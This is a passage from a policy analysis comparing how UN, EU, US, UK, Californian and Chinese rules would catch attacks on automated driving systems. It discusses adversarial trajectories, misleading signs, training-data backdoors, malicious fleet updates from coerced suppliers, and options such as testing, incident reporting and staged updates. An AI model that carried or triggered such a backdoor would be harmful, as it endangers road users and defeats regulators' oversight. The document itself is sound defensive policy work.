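An ADS could fail this standard by overreacting to the drifting car, and nobody would have to decide whether the drift was an attack. A careful human who sees another car drift half a metre within its own lane might ease off the accelerator, so an ADS that brakes fully is driving worse, whether the other driver is tired or malicious. The same reasoning applies to a vehicle that stops for a T-shirt or fails to pass two boxes outside its lane.

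A manufacturer's most likely defence is that nobody could have expected the attack. Regulators will check that the manufacturer's test scenarios cover "reasonably foreseeable conditions", according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). This defence might work for a path that an attacker calculated to the centimetre against a secret predictor, but it is weak for a simple drift, because researchers have been publishing such attacks since 2022. Regulation 185 already has a table of behaviours by pedestrians, cyclists and animals. If regulators want every company to consider a driver who pretends to cut in, they could add that behaviour to the table.

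Comparing an automated vehicle with a human driver doesn't reveal a backdoor that nobody has triggered yet, so a safety case made in good faith can be persuasive even if it is wrong.

Regulators are still working out how to apply the new rules. GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks UN vehicle regulations, lists several papers from September and October 2026. The UK found requirements in Regulation 185 with no matching provision for assessing them, so a company could have a duty that no one checks. Japan wants to consider specific requirements for end-to-end models because they are opaque. In another paper, the UK suggests possible requirements for how an ADS should behave when it doesn't get the remote support it expects. Such requirements would be useful if remote support were overloaded again, as it was during the San Francisco stoppages, whether by accident or deliberately.

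In January 2026, China's delegate said China was basing its own ADS regulation on the draft global rules, with more detailed provisions (UNECE's *ADS* (2026)). The UK passed its Automated Vehicles Act in May 2024 but planned to start pilot services in 2026 and not to open the full authorisation scheme until the second half of 2027.

### The law that describes these attacks best

The most relevant wording is in Article 15 of the EU's AI Act, which requires high-risk AI systems to have suitable protection against tampering with training data and against "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake". An attacker could plant a backdoor by tampering with training data, and the inputs described include both misleading signs and adversarial trajectories.

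For vehicles, though, these duties apply only indirectly. The NIS Cooperation Group explains that EU type approval, the process for approving a vehicle model before sale, must take the Act's requirements into account. It gives 2 August 2027 as the planned date. According to the National Law Review, an amending law that entered into force in July 2026 postponed the duties to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, so that date is the relevant one for vehicles. Nobody knows yet what evidence an authority will accept to show that a predictor can withstand hostile drivers.

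Until then, the EU relies on Regulation 155 and its own 2022 rules for fully automated vehicles. It requires manufacturers to document that an automated driving system is "free of unreasonable safety risks" to the vehicle's occupants and other road users. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act sets security requirements for digital products but exempts vehicles because Regulation 155 already covers them, so it doesn't fill that regulation's gaps.

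### A supplier under orders

In its assessment for the EU, the NIS Cooperation Group says that type approval "does not sufficiently mitigate" the risks from suppliers under pressure from a hostile state. The group explains that the process exists mainly for traffic safety, and that a supplier can bypass many of its controls by using access it already has. It also doubts that the authorities that approve vehicles have the resources to counter state-backed threats.

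UN Regulation No. 156, which covers software updates, has a similar gap. It requires manufacturers to protect the update process but leaves them to check the content of their own updates, so it offers little protection against a malicious update from the manufacturer.

In non-binding recommendations, the group calls on the Commission and member states to find proportionate ways to reduce dependence on high-risk suppliers, especially for systems that make driving decisions or can receive remote updates. It also recommends that member states buy from several suppliers, be able to exclude risky ones from critical supply chains, and share information about incidents.

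The United States has gone further by barring the sale of passenger vehicles whose connectivity or ADS software comes from companies with sufficient ties to China or Russia. The Commerce Department issued the rule in January 2025. The software ban starts with model year 2027, and a ban on connectivity hardware follows with model year 2030.

The main advantage of the ban is that it doesn't require anyone to find a backdoor. However, an insider at an American company or a supplier in a third country could still plant one. The ban also reduces competition and keeps out some vehicles that may be safe. How much harm this does depends partly on how good those vehicles are. The ban's benefit depends on how likely a serious conflict between states is.

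### Voluntary guidance and state permits in America

In the United States, an ADS doesn't need federal approval before it goes on the road. NHTSA can investigate defects and order recalls, so it could act if a vehicle repeatedly braked for harmless drifting, but only after the problem had appeared in traffic.

NHTSA's cybersecurity guidance from 2022 is more specific than Regulation 155 about attacks on AI. It recommends that manufacturers consider altered road signs, lidar spoofing and inputs that cause machine-learning errors, but it is voluntary. NHTSA is now updating its separate guidance on automated driving systems. GlobalAutoRegs lists 15 possible chapters, including ones on safety cases, remote assistance and work zones, but none has cybersecurity in its title. NHTSA is accepting comments until 31 July 2027.

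The federal government is also trying to reduce regulation. According to Covington's *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026), NHTSA published 14 final rules on 3 June 2026 to remove obsolete text from its vehicle safety rules. This makes a new federal test for these attacks less likely soon, though it doesn't weaken any defence against them.

California has more direct control because a company needs a state permit to run driverless vehicles. To get one, the company must certify that its vehicles can detect and respond to cyberattacks and false messages. This wording, too, covers intrusions better than hostile driving. The state can also restrict a service after granting a permit, as it did when it ordered Waymo off the freeways. Since July 2026, companies have had to direct their vehicles away from an area within two minutes of a request from emergency officials. That should help ambulances,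 provided that the vehicles still respond to the company.

### What each regime would catch

The table is a judgement about how the rules would probably work in practice.

| Regime | Adversarial trajectory | Misleading sign | Backdoor | Supplier under orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 155 | Only if treated as another relevant risk | Only if treated as another relevant risk | Listed, but hard to detect | Partly, unless the manufacturer itself is under orders |
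| New UN rules on ADS | Probably, as bad driving | Probably, as bad driving | Unlikely before it is triggered | Unlikely |
| EU AI Act | Yes in its wording, but not yet in force for vehicles | Yes in its wording, but not yet in force for vehicles | Yes in its wording, but hard to check | Partly, through its duties on training data |
| US federal rules | After harm, through recalls | Voluntary guidance, then recalls | Unlikely before it is triggered | Yes, for Chinese and Russian suppliers |
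| California | After incidents, through permits | After incidents, through permits | Unlikely before it is triggered | No |
| UK Act | Probably, as bad driving | Probably, as bad driving | Unlikely before it is triggered | Unlikely |
| China's security standard | No | No | Partly, through software controls | Partly, through supplier management |

Regulators can best deal with attacks that make a vehicle drive visibly worse, because they can judge the driving without understanding the attack. Most of these attacks target one vehicle at a time. Regulators are least likely to catch a hidden fault that could affect a whole fleet.

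### Testing before approval or monitoring afterwards

Before approving a vehicle, an authority could require a closed-track drift test like the one suggested earlier, with boxes and misleading signs added beside the road. The authority could vary the distances and keep some scenes secret so that a company couldn't tune its software just to pass.

Monitoring can catch weaknesses that the test misses, but only if companies look for events that don't end in a crash. The European Commission has proposed tracking warning signs such as near misses, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Researchers tested some possible measures on a dataset of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The distance to the vehicle ahead separated crashes from normal driving fairly well. It would rank a randomly chosen crash as more dangerous than a randomly chosen stretch of normal driving about 88% of the time.

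That result is about human driving, though, and a near miss doesn't show whether anyone intended it. A regulator could see from a rise in needless braking that something had changed, and the company would then have to find out whether the cause was a software update, road works or a popular video.

### Reporting a suspected attack

Under Regulation 155, manufacturers must report the results of their security monitoring, including new cyberattacks, "at least once a year". A yearly report could come long after someone posts a working trick online. A company also has no clear duty to report hostile driving if it doesn't regard it as a cyberattack.

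Guidance on the new UN rules may broaden the range of security problems that get reported. A proposal in UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document* would replace a reference to "compromised" electronic control units, the small computers that run a vehicle's functions, with any cybersecurity threat to safety-relevant units. Reporting would then cover attempted attacks as well as successful ones. But the proposal would also delete a reference to manipulation of the automated driving system's (ADS's) control channel, and it doesn't clearly cover attacks on a vehicle whose electronics are working perfectly.

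In the United States, NHTSA wants to renew its incident reporting for ADS and driver assistance, with simpler requirements and more focus on safety-critical information. Simpler reports are cheaper for companies, but regulators may learn even less from them about needless braking that hurts nobody.

A better rule could require companies to report any repeated pattern of false forecasts followed by hard braking, even if they cannot prove intent. Companies would object that these reports could contain private data about innocent drivers and teach attackers what works. Both concerns are reasonable, so the detailed reports should probably go to a regulator in confidence, with only the totals made public. The UK's Act also provides for inspectors who investigate incidents to find the causes rather than assign blame. They could investigate a case where a car drifted without hitting anything.

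### Limiting updates to a whole fleet

Regulators could bar companies from updating a whole fleet at once. In the earlier example, an attack stops 2,000 moving robotaxis and causes 20 injury crashes. If the company could update only 10% of its vehicles on the first day, malicious software that acted immediately would stop 200 vehicles and cause about two injury crashes, and the company could then halt the update. The limit would not help if the software were set to activate only after the whole fleet had been updated.

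The same limit would slow down urgent safety repairs. A regulator could exempt them, but a manufacturer under orders would then label its malicious update as urgent. Requiring approval from an independent body outside the manufacturer's country would close that loophole if the body could examine the software, but checking every retrained model would take a lot of expertise.

The Netherlands has proposed the opposite approach for AI in vehicles. Under its plan, as summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, regulators would check how a company manages its data, development, testing and changes, so they would not have to approve each updated model again. This is practical when models change often, but it depends on the company being honest. It would protect much better against a careless engineer or a single dishonest one than against a manufacturer acting for a government.

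### Punishing interference

Criminal law already covers many of these attacks. In England and Wales, the Road Traffic Act 1988 makes it an offence to intentionally interfere with a vehicle or traffic equipment, or put something on a road, if this is obviously dangerous. The maximum sentence is seven years. Driving dangerously near a robotaxi is also an ordinary driving offence.

In 2022, the UK's Law Commissions recommended a further offence for people who wrongfully interfere with automated vehicles and cause death or serious injury. A specific offence would make it clear that tricking a robotaxi can do harm, and it might have helped in Denver, where the district attorney's office at first saw no crime.

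Penalties would probably deter some pranksters and impatient drivers, but a supplier coerced by its government has more to fear from that government than from a foreign court. A law that punished anyone who made a robotaxi brake would also cover confused pedestrians and tired drivers, and might make people criminally liable for braking caused by a company's poor software. Requiring proof of intent avoids this, but prosecutors will rarely be able to prove it against a driver who drifts within their own lane.

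### The cost of delay, and of waiting

The strongest argument against heavy rules is that they could keep safer vehicles off the road. Suppose attack testing delayed 50 million robotaxi miles, about three months of Waymo's driving, and people drove those miles instead. The delay would lead to about 155 more injury crashes based on Waymo's own comparison with human drivers, or about 60 based on the IIHS rates. If one successful attack in ten injures someone, the testing would have to prevent between 600 and 1,550 successful attacks to offset those crashes.

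This is a good argument against a slow approval process, but not against a short test. Waymo's vehicles drive about 550,000 miles a day, so on the same assumptions a one-day delay would lead to at most two more injury crashes. A company could avoid any delay by running the test while it prepares the rest of its safety case. The comparison also assumes that the delayed vehicles are as safe as Waymo's, which a new company still has to prove.

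The opposing argument, that regulators need to act before the first attack, is not very convincing for roadside attacks, because the first few would affect one vehicle each and the company could learn from them. However, repairs can take months and may not work, as with Waymo's school-bus fault.

The case for regulating before an attack happens is much more convincing for attacks through suppliers and updates, because the first such attack could stop or crash thousands of vehicles. A government could ban the supplier the next day, but the supplier's software would already be in vehicles across the country. Removing it might require an update from the company that caused the attack.
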